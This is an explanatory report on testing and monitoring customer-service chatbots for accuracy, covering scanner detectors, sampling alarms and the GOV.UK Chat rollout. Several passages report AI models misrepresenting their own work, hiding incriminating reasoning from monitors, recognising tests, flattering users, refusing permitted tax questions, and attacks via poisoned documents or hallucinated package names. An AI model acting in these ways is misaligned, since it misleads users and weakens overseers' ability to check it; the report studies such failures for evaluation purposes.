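Mistral Small scored higher than Kimi K2 at rejecting false claims with the first and third detectors, but lower with the second. For Kimi K2, the two classifiers disagreed on at least 44 of the 150 replies. Somebody would have to read the replies to find out which classifier was more accurate.

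The first classifier is the probe's main detector, and its training data may explain some of the disagreement. According to Hugging Face's *refutation_detector_distilbert*, the examples came from GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1 June 2023, and each contained only the first sentence of a reply. The classifier may therefore be less reliable with newer models that word their corrections differently or put them later in a reply. The contradiction detector reads at most 256 tokens.

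A fourth detector looks for safety messages, using keywords from old ChatGPT replies. Only one of Kimi K2's 150 replies passed. That low score isn't a fault in itself, because a customer with a false belief needs a correction more than a refusal. A chatbot that refused to discuss any false claim could pass every time and still leave customers misinformed.

None of these detectors checks whether the correction is right. If a customer asks the furniture retailer's chatbot for the 60-day return form, it might reply, "That's not correct. You have 14 days." The reply would probably pass because it refutes a false claim, but the real period is 30 days.

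The snowball probes are questions meant to lead a model into a false answer. They ask for impossible flight routes, for US senators who don't exist, and whether certain prime numbers are prime. Only a short version of the flight questions runs by default, according to garak's list of settings. According to garak's documentation, the detectors that grade the replies pass those that don't begin with a yes or no, so a model that skipped the "yes" and described an impossible flight route in detail would pass.

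Another garak detector looks for invented software packages in the code that a model writes. Unlike the others, it has an answer key, a stored list of real packages. The introduction to garak's documentation dates the default list of Python packages to 9 December 2021, but the settings further down the page name one from 31 October 2024. With either list, the detector would wrongly flag a real package published after that list's date.

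An answer key that is newer than the model can cause the opposite mistake. If the model invents a package name and somebody registers it before garak's developers compile the list, the detector will treat the invention as real. Some of these registrations are malicious. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open community that ranks AI security risks, describes in *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* how attackers find names that coding assistants often invent, then publish harmful code under those names. The detector could therefore pass the most dangerous inventions. A retailer's reference answers can go out of date in the same way.

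Promptfoo's two main plugins for detecting false statements rely on a judge's general knowledge. The hallucination plugin sends the chatbot requests for information that is false, unlikely to exist or impossible to verify, such as the top five authentic Namibian restaurants in Savannah, Georgia. Promptfoo's *Hallucination Plugin* lists seven criteria for grading the reply, including demonstrably false statements, unsupported claims, self-contradiction, overconfidence and invented details. In a good reply, the chatbot admits that it can't confirm five such restaurants.

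The overreliance plugin gives the chatbot a request containing a mistake, such as a plan to ski in Argentina in December, when it is summer there. According to Promptfoo's *Overreliance Plugin*, the grading considers whether the chatbot notices the mistake, corrects it accurately and clearly, and addresses any danger. (Here "overreliance" means that the chatbot trusts the user too much, whereas in OWASP's entry on misinformation it means that users trust the chatbot too much.) These criteria are sensible, and a capable judge can apply them to seasons and restaurants, but not to the retailer's rules unless somebody supplies those rules.

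### How a chatbot can pass a scan and misstate the mattress rule

Suppose the retailer's system prompt contains the 30-day return period but not the exception for mattresses. The security team runs a scan of 400 prompts, collects 2,000 replies and finds no hits. The next day a customer asks, "can i return the matress i got last week", and the chatbot replies, "Yes, you can return it within 30 days of delivery." The customer unwraps the mattress to try it and can no longer return it.

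The scan missed this error partly because none of its probes included a question about mattresses. Scanners test whether attacks succeed, but this customer wasn't attacking the chatbot. Most false answers probably arise this way, since most customers ask ordinary questions. OWASP gives a similar example in which a company loses a lawsuit because its medical chatbot wasn't accurate enough, with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends evaluations for measuring whether a system behaves as intended, and red teaming for testing it with adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs.

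The detectors wouldn't have helped even if the security team had given them this exchange. The reply contains no private data, abuse or invented software package. A general judge looking for false statements would have no reason to flag it, because many shops do accept returned mattresses. Giskard's *How the Scan Works*, the documentation for another scanner, explains that its LLM judge has no correct answer to compare a reply with. The judge applies a written rule, for example by checking whether the chatbot gave investment advice.

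A chatbot can also fail a scan with an accurate answer. According to Giskard's *What the Scan Looks For*, a bank's chatbot fails if it gives a customer investment advice, even accurate advice, because the bank isn't licensed to give it through that channel. Such failures are worth finding, but they aren't factual errors.

A scan with no hits also gives little evidence about attacks it didn't try. The rule of three doesn't apply to the 2,000 clean replies, because garak collected five for each prompt and the prompts weren't a random sample of attacks, let alone of customers' questions. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that probes that follow a fixed plan cover only some of what people might type, so they included probes that adapt to the target's replies, but those are still designed to elicit failures such as toxic language.

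When a tester limits the number of cases in a Giskard scan, the program divides them among its generators at random, and some may get none. A category with no cases shows no failures, so the retailer should check how many replies each category contains before reading the pass rates.

Security and accuracy results also differed in a live service, GOV.UK Chat, which blocked all 508 recorded jailbreak attempts but scored 90% on accuracy.

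### Building tests from the operator's documents

A defender of scanners could fairly reply that nobody has to use them only with their standard probes. Giskard offers a quality scan alongside its vulnerability scan. The tester supplies the operator's documents, and the program writes questions from them and compares the chatbot's answers with the text. Giskard illustrates its five kinds of question with a bank's policies. For the furniture retailer, they might look like this:

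| Kind of question | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Can I return a mattress I've unwrapped?" | Contradicting the returns page |
| Sycophantic | "Since I get 60 days, I can still return a sofa from six weeks ago, can't I?" | Agreeing with the false premise |
| Out of scope | "What does it cost to rent a sofa?" (no document covers rentals) | Inventing a price |
| Multi-topic | "If I send the mattress back, when will I get my money?" | Missing the returns rule or the refund rule |
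| Split | "My sofa came on Monday", then "How long have I got?" | Forgetting the first message |

The report also groups failures by whether the model, the document search or the conversation history may have caused them. This could help the retailer decide whether to change the model or repair its search index.

A quality scan might well have caught the mattress error, but only because the retailer supplied the rule. The scan also measures groundedness, so it may miss errors that come from the old 60-day page. It generates its questions from documents, and these could be easier than real users' questions, as generated questions were for the Warsaw student chatbot. If the tester forgets to supply documents, the program gives a warning and generates no questions, but Giskard notes that the result otherwise looks like a clean run.

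The other tools can be extended in similar ways. garak accepts new probes, promptfoo accepts custom prompts and policies, and PyRIT's datasets can contain harmless questions as well as attacks. A retailer could use any of them to test accuracy by putting in its customers' questions and grading the replies against its own reference answers. The tool would save programming work, but the retailer would still have to choose representative questions and write correct answers.

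### Misinformation as a security risk

Security specialists already treat false answers as a risk. The OWASP project ranked misinformation ninth among its ten risks for 2025 (LLM09:2025) and used the Air Canada case as an example. The *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), released in August, moved misinformation up to seventh.

The ranking method explains the move. According to the security company Invicti in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), three-quarters of the weight came from a vote by practitioners and one-quarter from a collection of 7,714 real incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners placed misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, so they don't show how often chatbots mislead customers. Still, the gap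 suggests that security teams underestimate the problem.

Listing a risk doesn't test for it, though. garak can group its results by OWASP category, and it tags both FalseAssertion and the snowball probes with "llm09". A chatbot could therefore score well in that category by rejecting false trivia and impossible flight routes, without being asked anything about the operator's business. The label is also easy to misread now, because number nine on the 2026 list is a different risk, weaknesses in how systems store and search documents.

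The best reason to include security testing in a truthfulness programme is that someone could tamper with the chatbot's sources. A chatbot that answers from documents will repeat false information if somebody adds it to those documents. Invicti points out that instructions planted in a document store persist after a conversation ends and can affect every later answer that draws on them. If an outsider could alter the retailer's returns page, the chatbot might misinform thousands of customers, even if it had passed an accuracy test the day before. A groundedness test wouldn't detect this, because the answers would match the altered page. Promptfoo has a plugin that tests for this kind of attack, and ordinary customer questions can't replace it.

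An operator therefore needs security to rely on its chatbot's answers staying true, but security isn't enough to make them true. A secure chatbot can still give the wrong return period. If nobody attacks an insecure chatbot, it might answer accurately for years.

### Running security and accuracy tests together

A security scan can show the retailer whether known attacks extract customers' data, change the chatbot's instructions or corrupt the documents it searches. To find out whether customers get true answers, the retailer also has to ask the chatbot questions that customers ask, compare its replies with reference answers from current policies, and test for lies and misleading replies. The report needs a separate line for each set of results. Somebody can check the claim "No hits in 2,000 replies to these garak probes", but readers may assume far more if the report says "passed misinformation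 testing".

As with any LLM judge, people should also grade some of the replies that passed. CSET found that more than half of the tools that could run tests used AI scorers, but that no tool explicitly supported human scoring. It also found no discussion of the scorers' reliability in the tools' documentation. Giskard does warn in its documentation that its judge can wrongly pass or fail a reply, and advises testers to read a conversation before acting on a reported failure.

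Both kinds of test should run after every significant change, because an improvement in one result can make the other worse. Suppose the retailer installs a stricter filter, and the attack success rate falls from 4% to 1%, but the share of answerable returns questions that the chatbot declines rises from 3% to 12%. The security scan would record only the lower attack success rate, so the retailer would need the accuracy test to detect the increase in declined questions. It could then adjust the filter and run both tests again.

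## Monitoring a chatbot after launch

A pre-launch test measures how a chatbot performs on the day of the test, and the result starts to go out of date once the service opens. Suppose the furniture retailer's chatbot launches with an error rate of 5%. In March the retailer extends its return period for sofas but updates only one of the two pages that mention it. In April it recalls a wardrobe, and hundreds of customers ask about a product that none of the test questions covered. In May the developer changes the underlying model. Any of these events could raise the error rate, even if the retailer hasn't changed the chatbot itself.

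A new model can affect a chatbot's honesty as well as its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company rolled back a new version of GPT-4o that had become sycophantic. Developers also retire old models, so Verint, which sells customer-service software, has to replace the models in its products about once a year, as Casey, Roberts and colleagues explain in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026).

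### The monitoring cycle

A monitoring system repeats six steps:

1. The service logs each conversation. The log needs the question, the reply as the customer saw it, the passages that the search returned, any tool calls, and the versions of the model, system prompt and documents. The operator removes personal details.
2. A program draws a random sample of answers, and a second sample of answers that are more likely to be wrong or harmful.
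3. Automatic checks look for signs of error.
4. People grade the random sample and the most worrying of the other answers, using the same rules as before launch.
5. Staff correct the cause of each serious error, which may be a page, the search or the system prompt.
6. They add the failed question to the test set and rerun the whole set, because a correction can break answers that used to be right.

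Detailed logs matter because the same wrong answer can have several causes. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial platform's chatbot that answers from help articles. On 309 past questions, the search included the right article in its top 50 results 97% of the time, but the program that sorts those results put it first only 56% of the time. Replacing the language model, Qwen3.5-27B, with GPT-4o raised the share of questions matched to the right article by less than one percentage point. The team therefore retrained the sorting program. On 200 unseen conversations, the share handled correctly throughout rose from 86.5% to 88.5%, a gain of four conversations that could easily be chance. It reached 92.5% when the team also trained the language model to choose better among the articles.

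When this chatbot hands a conversation to a person, the support agent's screen shows the question, the chatbot's attempted reply and the articles it could have used. The agent marks the right article. If no article covers the question, the team knows to improve the search or write one. The team replays past conversations before adopting any change. This method provides expert grades with little extra work, but it covers only conversations the chatbot failed to resolve. A customer who accepts a wrong answer never reaches an agent, so operators still need the random sample.

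Wu and colleagues also compared the new system with an older one while both were live. Reviewers graded 1,508 sessions from each and judged 89.5% of the new system's sessions accurate, against 79.0% of the old one's. If the samples were random, the 10.5-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about 2.6 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. But customers reached the two systems through different entry points, so one system may have received easier questions. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as descriptive. Operators can avoid this problem by randomly assigning customers to the two versions.

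### Random samples and alarm limits

The error rate in a weekly sample goes up and down by chance, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when a rise deserves investigation. A common rule sets the limit three standard errors above the usual rate. If b is the baseline error rate and n is the number of answers graded each week:

alarm limit = b + 3 × √(b × (1 − b) ÷ n)

With a baseline error rate of 5% and 400 answers, the standard error is 1.09 percentage points and the limit is about 8.3%. The retailer should investigate if graders find 34 or more wrong answers. If the true rate is still 5%, graders will find that many in only about one week in 500.

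A rule that gives so few false alarms can miss moderate problems. If the true error rate doubles to 10%, the first week's sample has about an 86% chance of triggering the alarm, but at 8% the chance is only about 38%. The retailer could add a second rule, such as two consecutive weeks above 7.2% (two standard errors over the baseline). This would raise the chance of detecting an 8% error rate within two weeks from about 62% to 74%, with few extra false alarms. Grading fewer answers makes the alarm less sensitive. At 100 answers a week, the main limit would be 11.5%.

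The baseline should be an average over several normal weeks, because a single week's 5% could be low by chance. The sample should include only one answer per conversation, since errors in the same conversation are often related. The grading also has to stay the same. If the retailer replaces its LLM judge, the flagged rate may jump even if the chatbot hasn't changed, so it should correct for the new judge's mistakes before comparing weeks.

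### Samples chosen for risk

As in the pre-launch test, the retailer needs to oversample safety questions, because a random sample of 400 answers would include only about eight of them. Other topics may deserve extra attention because models often get them wrong. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 163 of 400 real conversations. The rate was highest, at 60%, for questions about mathematics and numbers and for questions about dates and times. A retailer's chatbot has to work with dates whenever a customer asks whether the 30 days are over.

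Users' behaviour can also help select which conversations to review. OpenAI has language models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then assess whether a mistake by the chatbot might explain it. The company uses mood only to find conversations worth inspecting, and doesn't train models to improve users' mood.

The operator has to reweight a sample chosen for risk, just as it weights test questions by topic. Suppose the retailer's automatic checks flag 1,000 of the week's 20,000 answers, and reviewers grade equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers:

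| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that week | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Answers graded | 200 | 200 |
| Graded wrong | 50 (25%) | 8 (4%) |

The reviewers found 58 errors in 400 answers, or 14.5%, which would set off the alarm. But flagged answers were half of the sample and only 5% of the traffic. The weighted error rate is:

0.05 × 25% + 0.95 × 4% = 5.05%

Nothing unusual has happened. The reviewers found almost three times as many errors to fix as they would expect in a simple random sample of 400, which is a good reason to choose answers this way. However, only 200 of the answers they graded came from the group that makes up 95% of the traffic, so the standard error rises from 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and the alarm limit would rise from 8.3% to about 9%.

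### Automatic signals and the errors they miss

A groundedness checker compares each claim in a reply with the passages the search supplied, and flags claims that the passages don't support. Unsupported claims are common. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers to questions about supplied documents. In one answer, ChatGPT wrongly framed a possible TikTok ban as a reciprocal measure by the United States.

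But a groundedness checker will pass "60 days" from the old returns page. It will also pass "yes, within 30 days" for a mattress, because it doesn't check for missing exceptions. Casey and colleagues compared a widely used groundedness score with human grades and estimated that it passed 75% of the wrong answers on one test set and 90% on another. They had only about two dozen wrong answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. A judge that they instructed to assess correctness against the full source text passed only an estimated 38% and 10%. Even that judge would accept an outdated source, so operators need to put expiry dates on their documents and remove old ones from the search index.

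Another approach is to ask the chatbot the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. A chatbot that is guessing will often guess differently each time. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues measured this disagreement with semantic entropy. Their method groups answers that mean the same thing, so "two weeks" and "14 days" count as one answer. In a simple version, if pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

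semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

Suppose the retailer's chatbot answers a question about refunds ten times. Seven answers give 14 days, two give 3 days and one gives 30 days. The entropy is 0.80, where 0 would mean all ten agreed and 2.30 would mean all ten differed. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) presents a later method that also measures how similar the answers are within and between groups, because strict grouping works less well for longer answers.

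The ten answers can agree and still be wrong. If the search always returns the old page, all ten will be "60 days" and the entropy will be zero. Generating ten answers also costs about ten times as much as generating one, so an operator may want to reserve this check for high-harm questions.

Complaints and low ratings cost nothing extra to collect, but customers often can't tell that an answer is wrong. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American users of generative AI rated a chatbot's reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Correct replies averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. One incorrect reply gave a starting dose for a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Customers may also give a low rating to a correct answer they dislike, such as a refusal to take back an unwrapped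 mattress.

The signals would respond differently to three of the retailer's errors:

| Error | Groundedness check | Repeated answers | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60 days", from the old page | Passes | Agree | After the retailer refuses a return |
| "Refunds take 3 days", a guess | Flags it | Often disagree | After the money fails to arrive |
| "Yes, within 30 days", for a mattress | Passes | Probably agree | After the retailer refuses a return |

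Two of the three errors could reach many customers before any signal appeared. People who know the current policy would recognise both errors as soon as they saw them in the random sample.

### Retesting when the model changes

An operator should rerun its full test set before it switches models. It can also run a smaller fixed set every night, in case the developer changes the model without notice. If several answers change and nobody has edited the documents or the system prompt since the previous run, an unannounced update is a likely cause.

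Casey and colleagues had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million conversations a month, mainly for contact-centre staff. They first removed candidate models that were unsuitable on cost or privacy grounds or couldn't reliably produce the required output format, then compared the rest with the old model on correctness, abstentions, speed and style. People had graded a sample of answers, so the team could allow for the automatic judge's mistakes. The team kept a model only if the 90% interval for its change in accuracy was entirely above zero.

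One of the two models Casey and colleagues chose, Qwen3-32B, improved estimated accuracy on the company's own questions by 9.8 percentage points, with an interval of 4.2 to 16.2. It abstained 3.2% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the old model. The calculation starts by assuming that any answer is as likely to be wrong as right, which pulls the estimates towards 50% and shrinks the differences between models. The estimates are therefore more reliable for ranking the models by accuracy than for measuring the gap between them. The researchers also tried adapting the system prompt to another candidate, Nova 2 Lite, but none of the new prompts was clearly better on both test sets.

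A test set can still miss questions that customers have only recently begun to ask. An operator can cover these by replaying recent conversations through the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this, in which researchers remove the old model's reply from recent ChatGPT conversations and have the new model write another. They count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, such as lying about tools, to forecast how often each will occur after release, then check the forecasts against live traffic. Across several releases and about 1.3 million conversations, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

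Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional test material.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that, in 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts did so 7 times. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as replaying conversations. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate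 was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the live one.

The retailer could replay last month's questions in the same way, but it would have to connect the new model to the current documents, search and tools. A replay also can't include questions customers will ask only after they discover what the new chatbot can do.

### Developers' measurements on real traffic

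For GPT-5, OpenAI measured factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web, and an LLM judge with web access checked their claims. The percentages come from a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
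| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The judge agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did. But with a quarter of the verdicts in dispute, the true rates could be well above or below these figures. The large gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3 is easier to trust, if the judge was equally reliable on both models' answers.

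OpenAI also measured deception, counting a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. An automatic monitor read the models' private reasoning in a large set of representative conversations. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If deception was more common in that dataset than in real traffic, a larger share of the flags on real traffic would be false alarms.

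OpenAI later estimated how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content on a sample resembling real traffic, but this doesn't measure accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI expects error rates on this set to be much higher than in ordinary use because the cases are especially difficult.

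The Astra card also reports two deception tests. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to admit that its search tool was unavailable ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent such behaviour. The results are evidence that Astra is more honest than its predecessor, but they don't measure how often either model deceives ChatGPT's users.

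Monitoring a model's reasoning for deception may also be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. A fall in the share of flagged replies could therefore mean that a new model deceives people less or that its reasoning reveals less of its deception. Operators can rely less on this monitoring by checking the chatbot's replies to customers against tool logs and reference answers.

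### What to do with a flagged answer

If a check flags a reply before the customer sees it, the operator can block it, add a qualification, label it as uncertain or hand the conversation to a person. The best choice depends on how often the flags are right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

In the retailer's example, a quarter of the 1,000 flagged answers were wrong. Blocking them all would stop about 250 wrong answers a week, but also 750 right ones. Customers would still get about 760 wrong answers among the 19,000 that the check didn't flag. Blocking may be reasonable for questions about fixing a wardrobe to the wall, where the retailer could have a person answer instead. For delivery questions, it would probably annoy more customers than it helped.

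A qualification works best when it states the missing condition. "You can return the mattress only if you haven't opened the packaging" helps the customer more than "Please check our returns policy". Staff who take over need to see the conversation and the chatbot's attempted answer so they can correct anything false the customer has already read. At the financial platform that Wu and colleagues studied, the language model can suggest a handover to a person, but fixed rules in ordinary program code determine when it happens.

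Labels seem to be a weak safeguard. Warren and colleagues added various confidence labels and source indicators to the replies in their experiment. Some participants saw high-confidence labels and others saw low-confidence ones, regardless of whether the reply was correct. On average, participants rated the accuracy of replies with high-confidence labels at 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those with low-confidence labels. The label changed people's ratings about as much as the reply's correctness did. A low-confidence label on a wrong answer would make customers slightly more cautious, but many would probably still believe the answer.

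People also disagree about what such labels mean. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked its answer. In the experiment, learning that an answer was wrong reduced people's trust more if the answer had been labelled high confidence. An operator that uses labels should therefore check them against graded answers, because a "high confidence" label misleads customers if, for example, a quarter of the answers that carry it are wrong.

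## GOV.UK Chat: one service tested from pilot to launch

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services, from income tax to driving licences, using the guidance on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built a prototype in July 2023 and officially launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. GDS published test results before the launch, and outside groups tried the live service soon after it, so readers can compare GDS's accuracy figure with the answers those groups received.

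### The prototype

The first version used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). GDS tested it in five phases and reported the results in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The first three phases were internal, and colleagues from across government tried to break the system. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase, and GDS invited 1,000 to the fifth.

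Nearly 70% of the 157 users in the survey data found the answers useful. Experts who checked a sample were less satisfied. Overall, the answers fell short of the accuracy that GOV.UK requires, and a few contained hallucinations, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK brand, so their satisfaction did not reliably indicate whether the answers were right.

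### The system and its six criteria

GDS later replaced OpenAI's technology with Anthropic's Claude (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). The fullest description of the newer system is *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025. At that time the chatbot could search about 100,000 of GOV.UK's 700,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. The search index updates whenever staff publish or update a page, which makes the chatbot less likely to quote an old version.

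A program first rejects any question containing a phone number, email address or card number. Claude then classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something GOV.UK can answer. If GOV.UK can answer it, the system searches for relevant passages, and Claude writes a reply with links to its sources. A language model then checks the reply in a separate call before the user sees it.

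In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS lists the six criteria it used to judge each new version:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | Replies strictly follow the GOV.UK passages that the search returned |
| Relevance and answer rate | Replies address the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK |
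| Factual completeness | Replies include all necessary details |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent |
| Reputational safety | The system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content |

A reply that repeats a mistake in GOV.UK's guidance could pass on groundedness and factual accuracy, because both use GOV.UK as the standard. None of the six directly measures whether a reader ends up believing something false.

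GDS divided the testing into three parts. Automated evaluation let developers check each change quickly, using questions with "ideal answers" and an LLM judge that measured qualities including factual precision and recall. Subject experts and content designers read real conversations to find faults the metrics might miss, while security specialists attacked the system. After release, automatic monitoring flags possible problems for people to review.

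### Two pilots and a score of 90%

GDS ran two public pilots, which it describes in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |

On the website, the chatbot sometimes failed to answer because a question was ambiguous, so GDS let it ask clarifying questions. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% "across all topics" in the latest. GDS credits its data scientists and better underlying models.

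Experts and automated tools assessed the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS says that inaccurate answers often dealt with only part of a question. Fewer than 10% of answers may therefore have contained a false statement, though an omission can do as much harm.

GDS doesn't say whether the 90% covers only questions the chatbot answered. If it does, 12 of every 100 in-scope questions got no answer, about 9 got an inaccurate answer and about 79 got an accurate one.

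GDS's account gives no confidence interval for the 90%, no measure of how often graders agreed and no results by topic. It also doesn't separate false answers from incomplete ones, or give the number of answers behind each accuracy figure. The missing interval matters least, since the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points if the 90% came from the 1,338 answers reviewed in the app pilot, or somewhat more because each user asked about four questions.

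The rise from 76% is harder to interpret because the questions may have changed along with the chatbot. The website pilot covered business rules and support, including tax (ICAEW, *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions*, 2024), while the later figure covers all topics. If the 76% came from that pilot, part of the gain could be due to easier questions. Running the old questions on the new version would show how much the chatbot itself improved, but the test sets aren't public.

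GDS also reports that the chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer AI assistants on government questions, but doesn't give the scores. The Open Data Institute's CitizenQuery-UK didn't include GOV.UK Chat, so it can't be used to check this claim.

### The launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) released the chatbot to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* reported this as 90% accuracy, though GDS didn't specify which measures it had repeated. If the pilot's accuracy and answer rate held, and every question was in scope, about 1,300 of the replies were inaccurate.

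The government's public messages about reliability were mixed. Its launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support with new AI tool*, promised "clear, reliable answers instantly". The guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), calls the tool experimental, warns that AI can confidently state false information and tells users to check answers through the links. It also advises them to clear old messages before changing the subject, because this makes answers more accurate.

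### What outside testers found

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, asked the chatbot common tax questions in May. Its report, *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), describes one good answer. When a tester asked whether £5,000 of bank interest required a tax return, the chatbot correctly said that the amount was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income and that other factors could still require one.

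But the chatbot also told LITRG that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax even though they received no money.

Another tester mentioned a pension of £33,000 and asked about paying back "my heating payment", meaning the winter fuel payment. The reply began with a confident no. That is correct if the pension is the person's only income, but the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so more than £2,000 of other taxable income would reverse the answer. The reply later suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line. GDS is considering displaying the start of each answer while the model is still writing the rest, which could make people more likely to stop early.

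The Times reported a similar problem with childcare. *The model is not the service* (Bearing & Course Advisory, 2026) gives the fullest account. Someone asked what would happen to their tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would stay eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level. Parents lose eligibility when their expected adjusted net income exceeds £100,000, so the reply could have been literally true. But it didn't mention that one more pound would put them over the limit, and it didn't ask about other income. A parent who relied on it could accept another small pay rise and lose the support.

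Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer, told The Times that the chatbot gave "misleading" answers to tax questions and seemed to be giving advice, despite the government's assurances. DSIT told National Technology News that the chatbot had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions. If The Times' account of the childcare reply is correct, that defence is hard to reconcile with GDS's own criterion that answers include all necessary details. It is understandable that the answers seemed like advice, since DSIT describes them as "personalised" in its record.

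Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, had told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's account of the pilots contains no comparison with human advisers, so it doesn't support that claim.

The consumer organisation Which? found omissions and refusals. When asked about tax on rent, the chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It didn't explain that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, or mention the new digital reporting rules for those earning more than £50,000. The chatbot did have access to information about those rules, because it explained them in detail when the tester asked about them directly.

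The chatbot repeatedly refused to say how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the tester reworded the question. Refusing avoids a wrong answer, but it is little help to someone looking for the published rules.

Users bear most of the risk. Which? explains that anyone who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC, the tax authority, may have to stand by its incorrect advice if relying on that advice was reasonable and enforcing the law would be extremely unfair. The app's repeated warnings make it difficult to argue that relying on it was reasonable. Air Canada's customer was in a stronger position, because the tribunal didn't expect customers to double-check the chatbot.

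### How 90% overall can include poor tax answers

The outside tests don't disprove the 90% accuracy figure. LITRG found lower accuracy than GDS had reported overall, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. It published examples but no error rate. Even if the chatbot answers 90% of tax questions accurately, a tester who asks 20 of them has about a 61% chance of getting at least two inaccurate answers.

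Tax answers could also be much worse than average without contradicting the overall score. Suppose a quarter of questions concern tax, and the chatbot answers 75% of those accurately and 95% of the rest:

0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 95% = 90%

In this example, one in four tax answers is inaccurate, compared with one in 20 on other subjects. Accuracy can vary just as much within tax. The answer to the question about bank interest depended on a single published threshold, while the question about the house required the chatbot to recognise a gift as a taxable event.

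Results by topic would show which explanation is right. GDS says tax is among the subjects people ask about most, so its reviewers have probably graded many tax answers already. If they had graded 335, a quarter of the answers reviewed in the app pilot, the margin of error for a result of 75% would be less than 5 percentage points. Separate figures for false and incomplete answers would also help, as would a measure of harm, because the overall score weights a wrong answer about a tax bill the same as a minor omission.

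### The 508 blocked attacks

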